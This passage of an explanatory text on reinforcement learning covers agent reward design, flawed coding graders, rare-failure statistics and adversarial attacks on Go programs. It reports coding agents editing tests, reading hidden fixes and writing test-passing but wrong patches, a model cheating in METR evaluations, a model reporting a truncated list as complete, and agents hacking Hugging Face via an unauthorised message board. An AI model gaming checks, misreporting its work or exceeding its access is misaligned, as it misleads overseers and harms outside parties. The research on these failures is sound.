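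The designer still has to decide what counts as one action. *Agent Lightning* (2025) treats each complete response from the model as one action. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides each command into tokens, the words and word fragments that a model produces one at a time. It attaches the reward to the last token because the environment responds only to complete commands.

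As in the sepsis studies, the length of a step changes the effect of discounting. Suppose an agent writes 10,000 tokens over 50 commands and receives a reward only at the end. At the start of the task, that reward counts for about 60% of its full value if γ = 0.99 is applied per command, but practically nothing if it is applied per token. *Agent Lightning* avoids the problem by adding up the rewards without discounting.

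### Fixing a bug for a reward of 0 or 1

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, studied SWE-Gym, a public collection of 2,438 training tasks from GitHub, the site where programmers share and discuss code. Each task includes a snapshot of a repository (the files of a software project), an issue (a report of a problem or a request), hidden tests, and the fix that the project's programmers wrote.

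One task comes from pandas, a Python library for data analysis. The issue asks for a warning when someone passes in JSON, a common data format, directly as text, because the project plans to drop this option. The state consists of all the files in the repository and the transcript of the agent's work so far. The agent observes the issue and whatever its commands have displayed, so a relevant file that it never opens stays out of sight. It can search, edit and run the code. The episode ends when it submits a patch, which is a set of changes to the files. The hidden tests then run, and the reward is

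R = 1 if every test passes, otherwise 0

Some of these tests fail on the original code and should pass after the fix, while others check that existing features still work.

Zhang and colleagues trained a model on such tasks with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common method that compares several attempts at the same task. In its simplest form, an attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, and training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so the passing attempts get +0.75 and the others −0.25. If all eight pass or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

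In one group, all eight attempts at the pandas task added the warning. The issue doesn't give the wording, but a hidden test requires the exact sentence that the project's programmers chose. Two attempts reproduced that sentence and passed. Four others failed only that test. Training therefore pushed the model towards guessing or remembering a sentence, which has little to do with fixing the issue.

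A programmer at work could have asked a colleague about the wording, but the agent has no action for that, just as the AI Clinician couldn't hand a patient over to a doctor. Some newer environments include other people. The newsletter SemiAnalysis describes tasks that combine a code editor with a copy of the chat program Slack, so that a message requesting a change can arrive halfway through.

The reward also doesn't measure maintainability, or how easily other programmers can understand and change the code later. A patch that copies the same ten lines into five files earns the same 1 point as one that includes them once. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass the tests, but some have better design trade-offs.

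*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report by the electronics company Xiaomi, describes one remedy, which is to add a grader that compares the attempts in a group after the tests have run. Solutions that all pass can then still earn different rewards. Xiaomi spent about $330,000 on grading, or 12.7% of the $2.6 million it spent on reinforcement learning for its larger model. The comparison also steers the model towards solutions that use fewer tokens, though their code is not necessarily easy to maintain.

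### Answering a customer for a share of the criteria

Few office tasks come with tests that a computer can run. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) simulates an online shop for PC parts, where the agent works in customer support. The state consists of more than 2,500 records, such as orders, warranties and stock levels, and the agent has 23 tools for searching and changing them.

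Suppose a customer asks whether a new graphics card will work in their PC. The agent looks up the customer's order, checks the parts against the compatibility rules and writes a reply. A language model then grades the reply against a rubric, a list of criteria that experts wrote for this task. One criterion, for example, is that the reply should point out that the power supply is too weak for the card. The reward is the share of criteria that the reply meets.

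Task designers also choose what the tools display. In one task, the agent had to find all orders for a product in November, but the search tool returned at most ten results and didn't indicate that there were more. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 received ten, which went back only to 18 November, and reported them as the complete list.

Mehta and colleagues at Surge AI trained an open model, GLM 4.6, on 1,000 tasks. After training, it met every criterion on 36.8% of 150 other tasks from the same shop, up from 25.4%. Surge AI sells training environments, so it has an interest in such results.

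Counting every criterion equally can rank replies in the wrong order. Suppose a task has ten criteria. A reply that promises a refund against the shop's policy but meets the other nine criteria earns 0.9. A reply that handles the refund correctly but fails two formatting criteria earns 0.8, so training favours the reply that breaks the policy.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tested a weighted version:

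r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_kc_k) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k)

where each c is 1 if the reply meets that criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The weight w is 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall. If the refund is essential, the two formatting points are optional and the other seven criteria are important, the reply with the forbidden refund earns 0.85 and the other 0.91. The order is now right, but the forbidden refund still earns most of the reward. A software task with hidden tests is the special case with a single criterion. The two kinds of grader can also work together: *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites a study in which a mix of exact checks and rubrics did better than either alone.

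Writing a rubric for every task is expensive, so Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write most of them from reference answers. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, a model trained with these rubrics scored 35.9%, compared with 34.8% for one trained with rubrics written by people. The score fell to 32.0% when the model writing the rubrics didn't see the reference answers, and to 23.9% when the judge gave each response a mark from 1 to 10 instead of using a rubric. GPT-4o mini, a small model, judged responses in both training and the final evaluation, so part of the gain may come from writing in a way that it scores highly.

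A rubric based on a reference answer can cover only the wishes that the answer reflects. Suppose the customer with the new graphics card keeps the PC in a bedroom and would hate a loud fan, but mentions neither. A good shop assistant might ask where the PC is kept. An agent that asks this meets no extra criterion and may lose points because its reply doesn't yet contain a recommendation.

The judge in the simulated shop scores only the final reply, which may not show that the agent also changed another customer's order by mistake. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) searches for side effects that the graders miss in two sets of office-style tasks. It also cites a test of model judges on 232 runs with harmful side effects. The judge that caught the most mistakes identified the type of mistake in only 24.1% of the runs.

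When an agent produces a file, the designer has to choose how to show it to the judge. *Agent-R²* (2026) converts text documents, slides and spreadsheets into images, and also gives the judge the spreadsheets' values and formulas. It uses images because having the judge open and inspect the files would have been too inefficient during training. However, an image of a slide can't show whether a colleague will be able to update its chart later.

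Even the office software can be simulated. In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025), one language model generates a realistic response to each of the agent's commands, and a prompted judge decides whether the task succeeded. The transition probabilities then depend on how accurately the simulating model reproduces the software's behaviour. On tasks that involve three applications, agents trained in the simulation did better than agents trained in the real environment. But if the simulation never includes a locked file or a full mailbox, the agent never practises dealing with one.

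### Buying and checking tasks

AI companies build some tasks themselves and buy others from start-ups and data suppliers. The people Barber and Denain interviewed mostly gave prices of $200 to $2,000 per task, and up to $20,000 for rare, complex software tasks. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, while one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a detailed copy of a product like Slack. Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much. Mechanize, which builds environments, estimates that training uses about $2,400 of computing power per task, so training on a faulty task can waste more money than the task cost to buy.

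Interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important sign of quality, and said a grader needs many rounds of revision to achieve it. They also check how often a model solves the task. Several wanted a success rate of at least 2% to 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts, because a task without any successes may be impossible. Another check is to have a second person solve the task without seeing the solution. Interviewees said the hardest part is managing contractors and maintaining quality as the number of tasks grows.

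A minimum success rate does little to detect a bad grader. The pandas task, with two successes in eight attempts, passes this check easily.

### How often graders are wrong

In 2026, OpenAI published audits of two well-known sets of software tasks. Companies use both sets to evaluate models rather than train them, but the tasks have the same format as SWE-Gym's, with a repository, a description and hidden tests.

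To build the first set, SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks in 2024 and kept 500. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least 59.4% of these tasks had serious flaws. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details of the solution that the description didn't, such as a function with a particular name. In 18.8%, they checked features that the description didn't mention. The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole set, because OpenAI chose these tasks for how often a model failed them. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, about 16% of the set would be flawed.

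OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* examines the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a replacement. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the set), while a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the set is broken and has withdrawn its recommendation. It says many of the flaws arose because programmers wrote the issues and tests for colleagues with whom they could discuss them at length, and because a test written to check one change may reject other good solutions.

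Audits of training tasks have found similar problems. Zhang and colleagues had Claude and GPT models examine every check in the tests that a fix must pass. If a model flagged a check as possibly rejecting a correct fix, a coding agent had to write such a fix and run the tests on it. This confirmed a fault in 1,091 of 2,001 tasks, or 55%. The models still had to judge whether the alternative fix was a reasonable reading of the issue. Two of the researchers independently reviewed 45 of the flagged checks without knowing the verdicts, and in 33 cases both found that the check required something neither the issue nor the code specified.

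Tests also accept wrong fixes. Among 1,854 different patches that passed the tests on audited tasks, 26.1% broke something that had worked before.

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) found lower rates in two other training sets. In SWE-smith, 6.9% of 873 rewarded patches were wrong, and in R2E-Gym, 5.4% of 485 were. These rates aren't comparable with those of Zhang and colleagues, who counted damage to other parts of the program, whereas Rajan counted a patch as wrong only if it failed in a case that the issue describes. No person checked Rajan's verdicts. The rate for SWE-smith lies between 6.4% and 10.5%, depending on which model reviews one accepts.

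One of the rewarded patches in SWE-smith removed a login service's check that requests arrive over an encrypted connection. The service passes its tests and works normally until someone sends an unencrypted request. The grader missed this edge case, so the training data contains the mistake as an example of good work.

### What a model learns from a faulty grader

Random errors in the tests do limited harm. If the tests accept a correct fix 90% of the time and a wrong one 10% of the time, correct fixes still earn more on average, so training still favours them. But real tests don't make errors at random. A set of tests that accepts a particular wrong program accepts it every time (*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, 2026). A model that finds that program more easily than the right one will earn most of its rewards with the wrong one.

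Estimates of how much such errors harm training vary. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* reports a preregistered experiment on small Python problems in which the errors made a difference of only 0.20 points on new problems. By contrast, *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* cites a study in which making half of the graders too lenient lowered the model's true capability by 7 points.

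Zhang and colleagues trained a fairly small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on different sets of 512 tasks, with three runs for each set. The table shows the average share of new tasks that the model solved.

| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified (397 tasks) | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original, with never-solved tasks replaced | 61.3% | 51.4% |
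| Audited | 62.6% | 56.2% |
| Audited, with extra tests against wrong fixes | 62.6% | 57.3% |

Training on the audited tasks gave better results than training on the original ones on both benchmarks, although the results of individual runs overlapped. Replacing the tasks that the model never solved, which resembles the industry's check on success rates, did not improve results overall. In the original set, 74% of the never-solved tasks had a test that rejected correct fixes, but all the attempts in a group usually failed, so the model learned almost nothing from them under GRPO. Most of the misleading training signal came from tasks like the pandas one, which the model sometimes solved. Such tasks supplied 19.5% of the groups that the model learned from.

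The extra tests against wrong fixes made no clear difference to benchmark scores. They may still have led the model to write fewer wrong fixes, but the benchmarks can't show whether they did, because their own tests also accept some wrong fixes.

### Shortcuts and the scoring of cheats

A grader can also fail because the agent finds a way to pass that the designer never considered. *LEGO-RL* (2026) lists the shortcuts that its coding agents took before the developers added defences. Agents read the project's version history, where they might find the fix, at rates of 4.6% to 20.5%. They edited the test files at rates of 2.4% to 19.4%, and downloaded the official fix in 1.9% of cases. The developers then hid the history, withheld the tests until grading and blocked network access.

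How well a grader resists such attempts depends on the model making them. Rajan asked language models to write patches that pass the tests for 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks without solving the problem. On 22.4% of the tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a patch that passed the tests but behaved differently from the official fix. The stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on 57.8% of the tasks on average. A grader that works at the start of training may therefore fail once the policy has improved.

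*Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (2026) proposes fixing the environment while training continues. The method leaves the reward for a suspicious attempt unchanged, because a penalty would encourage the model to disguise its shortcuts. It then writes a repair, which it uses only if automatic checks show that it blocks the shortcut and still accepts valid solutions. Learning such shortcuts may affect more than code quality. Rajan cites research in which reward hacking learned in real coding environments led to broader misalignment, meaning harmful behaviour beyond the original tasks.

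The way evaluators score cheating can greatly change the measured ability of a model. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes half of the time. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same setup. The estimated time horizon was about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40) when these attempts were counted as failures, 71 hours (13 to 11,400) when they were left out, and more than 270 hours when they were counted as successes.

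The three estimates are based on the same work by the model, but the highest is more than twenty times the lowest. METR considers none of them a robust measurement. METR could choose among scoring rules after it found the cheats, but in training, an undetected cheat counts as a success and the model learns from it.

Barber and Denain write that models had become better at avoiding reward hacking over the previous year. METR's result shows that a newer model isn't always better at this. METR also warns that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

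### Everything the tools can reach

The braking system and the AI Clinician can only pick from a short, fixed list of actions. An agent with a command line can type any command, so its action set includes everything its tools let it do. It can reach other files on the same computer and, if there is a network connection, other people's computers. Instructions can forbid some of these actions, but only a technical barrier can make them impossible. A grader that checks only the final patch or reply gives no weight to anything else the agent does.

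In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, over several days. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents used an unauthorised shared message board to coordinate the attack.

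## Why a policy that usually succeeds can still fail catastrophically

The tests for the login service missed the removed encryption check because none of them sent an unencrypted request. A whole policy can hide a rare failure in the same way. Suppose a driving policy causes a serious collision once in every 100,000 episodes. The chance that it completes 1,000 test episodes without one is

(1 − 0.00001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99

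If 100 developers each tested such a policy, about 99 would see no failures. If it then drove a million episodes on public roads, it would cause about ten serious collisions.

### What a perfect record shows

Call the failure rate p and the number of test episodes n. If the episodes are independent, the chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high failure rate makes a perfect record unlikely, so a perfect record is evidence against high values of p. By the usual convention, a tester rules out every value that would produce a perfect record less than 5% of the time. The highest value left satisfies

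(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a policy runs for n episodes without a failure, its failure rate is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to doctors and surgeons who read about a complication rate of zero, as long as the sample has more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has performed 100 operations without a particular disaster can rule out only rates above about 3%.

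The same is true of some driving results. Chae and colleagues' braking system had no collisions in 10,000 simulated trials at a time to collision of 1.5 seconds, but its collision rate under those conditions could still be 3 in 10,000. One of Asodia and colleagues' policies succeeded in all 100 episodes behind a small parked vehicle, but its failure rate there could still be 3%.

If the policy that fails once in 100,000 episodes passes all of 1,000 tests, the upper limit on its failure rate is 3 in 1,000. This limit is valid but 300 times the true rate, and it would allow 3,000 collisions in a million episodes. In general, after n tests without a failure, the limit allows about 3N/n failures in N episodes of real use. To bring that number below one, a developer would have to test the policy for more than three times as many episodes as it will ever drive.

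The rule also depends on conditions that are easy to break. The episodes must be independent, so if a developer runs 100 simulated scenes ten times each and nothing varies between the runs, n is 100, not 1,000. The same unchanged policy must drive every episode. Every episode must also succeed, because one failure raises the upper limit to about 4.7/n. If the developer repairs the policy after that failure, the earlier episodes can't count toward a new 3/n limit, because a different policy drove them.

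### 275 million miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, used this reasoning to ask how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove themselves. They write R for the chance of getting through one mile without a failure and C for the confidence level, which gives

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

In the United States in 2013, 1.09 people died in road accidents per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, the cars would need to cover 275 million miles without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Injuries are more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so the same demonstration for injuries would take only about 4 million miles without one.

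Even a car with half the death rate of human drivers would probably fail this test. It would cause an average of 1.5 deaths over 275 million miles, so it would have only a 22% chance of completing them without one. Once deaths occur, the developer has to estimate their rate. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a rate near the human one to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, and therefore 8.8 billion miles of driving. The same 100 cars would need 400 years to drive that far. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers can't demonstrate this kind of safety by test driving alone before they sell the cars.

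Ten years later, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has driven almost the distance in the first calculation, mostly while carrying paying passengers. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Its figures imply about three crashes causing serious injury or death, compared with the 58 it would expect from human drivers on the same streets. This is strong evidence about serious crashes in general, but not about deaths, which Waymo counts together with serious injuries. Clubic, in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026), reports that the company doesn't yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

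It isn't clear whether the record is free of deaths. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026) reports that in September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car and fell onto the road, where another car hit and killed the rider. Whether this counts as a failure depends on the definition, which someone should choose before counting. The rule of three also doesn't fit the rest of the record neatly, because Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, while Kalra and Paddock's death rate covers all roads.

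The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers run, did its own comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers, using 50 million of Waymo's miles. Clubic reports that it found 68% fewer crashes per mile for Waymo overall, but 4% more in Austin. An average over several cities can hide a worse result in one of them, much as an average over episodes hides a rare collision.

### Why training learns little from rare failures

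Under the earlier reward of 100 points for a successful trip and −100 for a crash, a policy that crashes on one trip in 100,000 has an average return of 99.998 points, which is 0.002 below perfect. If ordinary delays make the return vary by about 10 points from trip to trip, detecting a gap that small takes about 100 million trips.

A larger penalty makes the gap bigger but no easier to see in a small sample. If a crash subtracts 10 million points, the true average falls by 100 points. Estimates from batches of 1,000 trips are correct when averaged over many batches, but nearly every individual estimate is badly wrong. About 99% of batches contain no crash, so their average looks perfect. In most of the rest, a single crash lowers the average by 10,000 points, a hundred times the true effect.

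Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that this problem affects learning as well as testing. A neural network learns by following a gradient, which indicates how a small change in each of the network's parameters would change the expected return. The training algorithm estimates it from a batch of n samples:

g = (Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Yₙ) / n

where Yᵢ is the contribution of sample i. Suppose that only a small share ρ of the samples is safety-critical, such as a near miss, and that the contributions of all the others cancel out in the long run. The algorithm could then replace the ordinary contributions with zeros and still get the right gradient on average. Liu and Feng prove that, if safety-critical samples have contributions of about the same size as the rest,

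variance using all samples ≥ (1/ρ) × variance using only the critical ones

If one sample in a million is critical, keeping the ordinary samples makes the variance at least a million times as large. The ordinary samples cancel out only in the long run, so in any real batch they add noise that can hide the few informative ones.

Suppose, for example, that each sample contributes either +1 or −1 to the gradient estimate, at random for ordinary samples but always +1 for critical ones. The true gradient is then ρ, the fraction of samples that are critical, while the noise in an estimate from n samples is about 1/√n. The noise shrinks to the size of the gradient only when n reaches 1/ρ², which is a trillion samples if ρ is one in a million. If the algorithm ignores the ordinary samples, it reaches the same ratio of noise to gradient with about 1/ρ samples, or a million.

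Liu and Feng also say that the variance grows exponentially with rarity, which means in proportion to 1/ρ because they measure rarity as a logarithm. Their theorem doesn't quite prove this, because it only compares two ways of estimating the same gradient. The variance would grow this way only if the variance of the critical-only estimate stayed roughly constant, but under their assumption about the size of the contributions, that variance shrinks as critical samples become rarer. In the example with +1 and −1, the noise stays the same and the gradient gets smaller, which also makes learning harder.

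The problem also gets worse as a policy improves, because a safer car runs into fewer dangerous situations to learn from. According to Liu and Feng, existing methods for unbalanced data can handle up to about a thousand ordinary examples for each rare one, but in driving the ratio often exceeds a million.

The obvious remedy is to train on more of the rare events, as Chae and colleagues did with their "trauma memory" of collisions. Liu and Feng's 2022 preprint, *“Curse of rarity” for autonomous vehicles*, points out that the data should also include near misses, because the algorithm needs to compare what led to a crash with what prevented one. Even a recording of a crash is mostly uneventful driving, so someone has to decide where the dangerous part begins.

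Liu and Feng suggest two other approaches. One is to build models that generalise better, as people do when they learn to drive with less than a hundred hours of practice. The other is to have cars avoid dangerous situations, for example with defensive driving rules or roadside sensors that see around corners. The second approach reduces accidents, but it also leaves fewer dangerous situations in the data.

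### Rare situations, unfamiliar situations and opponents

So far, the tests and the real episodes have come from the same conditions. For a situation x, let P(x) be its probability in the tests and f(x) the probability that the policy fails in it. The rule of three limits the average

P(x₁)f(x₁) + P(x₂)f(x₂) + …

over all situations. A child who runs out from behind a parked van adds little to this sum because it seldom happens, but it does happen in ordinary traffic, so enough testing in ordinary traffic will eventually include it. Testing can reveal such a failure without making it easy to fix. If the designer gave the child the same state as a harmless situation, as with the pedestrians at the kerb, more training won't separate them.

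*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) explicitly limits its analysis to the probability that a measure of safety, such as the time to collision, falls below a threshold "under standard traffic conditions". It uses this approach rather than trying to prove that a car always behaves correctly, because nobody can define correct behaviour for every case. For example, a car might run a red light to escape an out-of-control lorry approaching from behind, and whether that was right depends on who else was at the crossing.

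The real world may include situations that never arise in the tests. Suppose a policy completes a million test episodes without a failure, so its failure rate under the test conditions is probably below about 3 in a million. If one real episode in 10,000 involves something new, and the policy fails in half of those, they cause 50 failures per million episodes. Another million successful tests under the same conditions would lower the limit without preventing any of these failures.

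Motorway roadworks may be an example. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports that in May 2026 Waymo stopped driving on motorways in Phoenix and other cities until it had fixed how its cars operate around construction sites there. Miles driven on city streets provide little evidence of how the cars handle motorway roadworks. Federal data listed no Waymo crashes connected with motorway construction in Phoenix, so a count of crashes there would not have revealed the problem either.

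An opponent breaks the rule of three more thoroughly. If someone wants the policy to fail and can influence the situation, the average over ordinary conditions no longer matters. The relevant quantity is

the largest f(x) among the situations the opponent can bring about

Suppose a game-playing program has a weakness that comes up once in a billion ordinary games. A million test games will almost certainly miss it. An opponent who can steer every game towards that weakness will win nearly every time, even though the test results showed no sign of it. The graders were in a similar position when the coding models looked for ways past them.

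### How a weak player beat a superhuman Go program

The best evidence comes from the board game Go, which shows how a policy can fail even when the task is formalised almost perfectly. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a group of enemy stones by surrounding it so that no empty points remain next to it, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. These rules translate almost directly into a reinforcement learning task. The state is the board plus any game history the rules depend on, the actions are the legal moves, and the reward is a win or a loss.

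*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores how the game might continue. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move. The researchers estimate that at 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

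The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, in games against a frozen copy of KataGo, which did not learn from them. Because the adversary started with random parameters and would have lost every game to the full KataGo, it first played early, weak versions and moved on to stronger ones as it improved. When the adversary planned ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. This method teaches a program to beat one particular opponent, even if that requires odd play, whereas ordinary self-play teaches it to beat a player like itself.

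The first adversary exploited the scoring rules. KataGo had trained under computer rules that give a player no points for an area that still contains enemy stones, even if those stones cannot avoid capture. The adversary left a few such stones in KataGo's territory and got KataGo to pass early, which ended the game before KataGo had removed them. The adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and its training took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

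Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while passing could still change the result. The repaired KataGo won all 1,000 games against the first adversary. By the rule of three, its failure rate against that opponent was at most about 0.3%, but this limit did not apply to other opponents. The researchers repeated the training against the repaired version, and the new adversary won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search.

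The new adversary exploited a different weakness. It led KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounded and captured the whole group, a loss that usually decides the game. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning was typically above 99% for most of the game, and often fell only one move before the capture.

More search helped, though less than one might expect:

| KataGo's search (visits per move) | Games | Adversary's win rate |
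|---|---|---|
| None | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The first two rows are for the repaired KataGo and the last two for the original. At 4,096 visits, the original did no better and lost 97.3% of 1,000 games. The last two win rates come from only 50 games each, so they are uncertain by more than 10 percentage points either way. But at 10 million visits, KataGo needs over an hour per move on a good home computer, so even deeper search would not be a practical defence.

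Amateurs easily beat the adversary, but it beats KataGo by reaching positions that KataGo misjudges. These positions presumably came up too rarely in self-play for KataGo to learn to judge them correctly. Wang and colleagues had expected KataGo to be unusually hard to exploit, because it plays far above human level and because each player in Go tries to find the other's mistakes.

### Three repairs and the attacks that followed

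In December 2022, KataGo's developer responded by starting 0.08% of the program's self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. This change defeated the existing adversary, which won none of 50 games against a later version of KataGo using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the updated networks. It won 47% of 400 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, again by capturing a ring, and 17.5% of 40 games at 100,000 visits.

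Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this repair and two others more thoroughly in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* They wanted a program that makes no losing blunder a person would avoid, that an attacker can't beat without a lot of computation, and that can make up for its remaining weaknesses with more search.

The first repair came from KataGo's developer, who by then had added more positions and more than doubled the amount of this training. The researchers trained several new adversaries against the repaired version. One captured rings as before. Another used a new attack, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no good reason. KataGo apparently played as if it could capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position made the recapture illegal. The network's input includes which moves are illegal, so it contained the information needed to avoid this mistake.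 The developer added positions from both attacks to the training, and the researchers then trained an adversary that beat the updated version with a larger ring.

For the second repair, the researchers automated the exchange over nine rounds, training KataGo against the latest adversary and then training the adversary against the improved KataGo. During each defensive round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its general strength. When it used at least a modest amount of search, each new version usually beat all the adversaries it had met. To test whether the protection extended to unfamiliar adversaries, the researchers trained a new one that had never played against the intermediate versions.

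The third repair changed the type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring areas of the board. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local method for judging whether a group is safe, and that this method might fail on large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. With enough search, the program reached the level of top human players. The original ring adversary still won 2.5% of games against it without further training, and most games after more training.

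The table gives the win rates of the new attacks that Tseng and colleagues trained against each repair.

| Repair | New attack | Search by the repaired program (visits) | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 version | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions, December 2023 version | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added positions, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
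| Nine rounds of training | Final-round adversary, ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Fresh adversary, ring | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Fresh adversary, ring | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The nine rounds of training did increase the computing power needed for a successful attack, so an attacker with little of it might give up. The fresh adversary, which used less than 5% as much computing power as the program it attacked, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096 visits, where further training barely improved its results. The final-round adversary did much better at high visit counts, but it used 26% as much computing power as the defended program.

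Even after thousands of training games in which the ring decided the result, the networks seem to have learned to deal with particular rings rather than to recognise rings in general. The new attacks differ from the old ones in the size of the ring and the stones inside it. To a person, these are minor variations that are about equally easy to handle, and amateurs can learn the defence.

The transformer also failed, so convolutional networks are probably not the cause, though a deeper transformer might do better. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A program that plays only copies of itself may learn to judge groups in a way that works well against those copies, and never meet an opponent that exposes the flaw. Most of the Go programs known to have the weakness were trained in a similar way, but the researchers didn't test a program trained by a different method, so their explanation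 remains a hypothesis.

They also found that defending against a fixed attack takes much less computing power than finding one. Over the nine rounds, the attacks used 18 times as much as the defences. If researchers could generate varied attacks with less computing power, a program might train against enough of them to become robust. Tseng and colleagues also suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or updating a program while people are still trying to exploit it. The three failed repairs are good evidence against assuming that greater average strength brings robustness, but much weaker evidence that nobody can make a robust Go program.

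### Whether such an opponent is realistic

The adversary had advantages that a road user wouldn't have. It could run KataGo's network on any position, as often as it liked, while KataGo never changed. The ring adversary's training took 2,223 days of computing time on a single V100 graphics processor, or 14% of what KataGo's training had used. A pedestrian can't practise millions of crossings against a fixed copy of a car's policy. A Go player also makes half of the moves, while one road user controls only a small part of the traffic. Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

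They answer that only discovering the strategy required this access. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied the adversary's games and learned to copy its strategy without a computer's help. On a public Go server, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot independent of the research team. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would almost certainly let a human professional beat anyone. He also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, at 100,000 visits each. Other people have since used ring attacks against several more programs, including ones whose code isn't public.

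The strategy transferred less well without a human to adapt it. The adversary trained on KataGo won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. That is still remarkable for a player that loses to amateurs, but an attacker who needs reliable wins would have to do more work. The human results matter more for the objection, because they show that people can teach each other to exploit a weakness once it has been found in an available program.

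How much this matters for a car or a medical system depends on whether anyone would benefit from making it fail. Many people had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before they did. The ring hardly ever came up for players who only wanted a strong practice partner, but it became a serious weakness once someone set out to win by any means.

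A driving policy could fail in the same way if, for example, someone found a manoeuvre that reliably made a robotaxi brake hard and used it to stage insurance claims. Waymo has more than 4,000 robotaxis in 15 cities, according to Clubic. If they all run the same policy, a manoeuvre that works on one will probably work on the others.

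## Writing tests for edge cases by hand

A developer who suspects that some manoeuvre makes a robotaxi brake hard can set up the manoeuvre in a simulator and see how the policy responds, without waiting for somebody to try it in traffic. Programmers have long tested software this way. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) adapted the practice to policies that work alongside people.

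### From programs to policies

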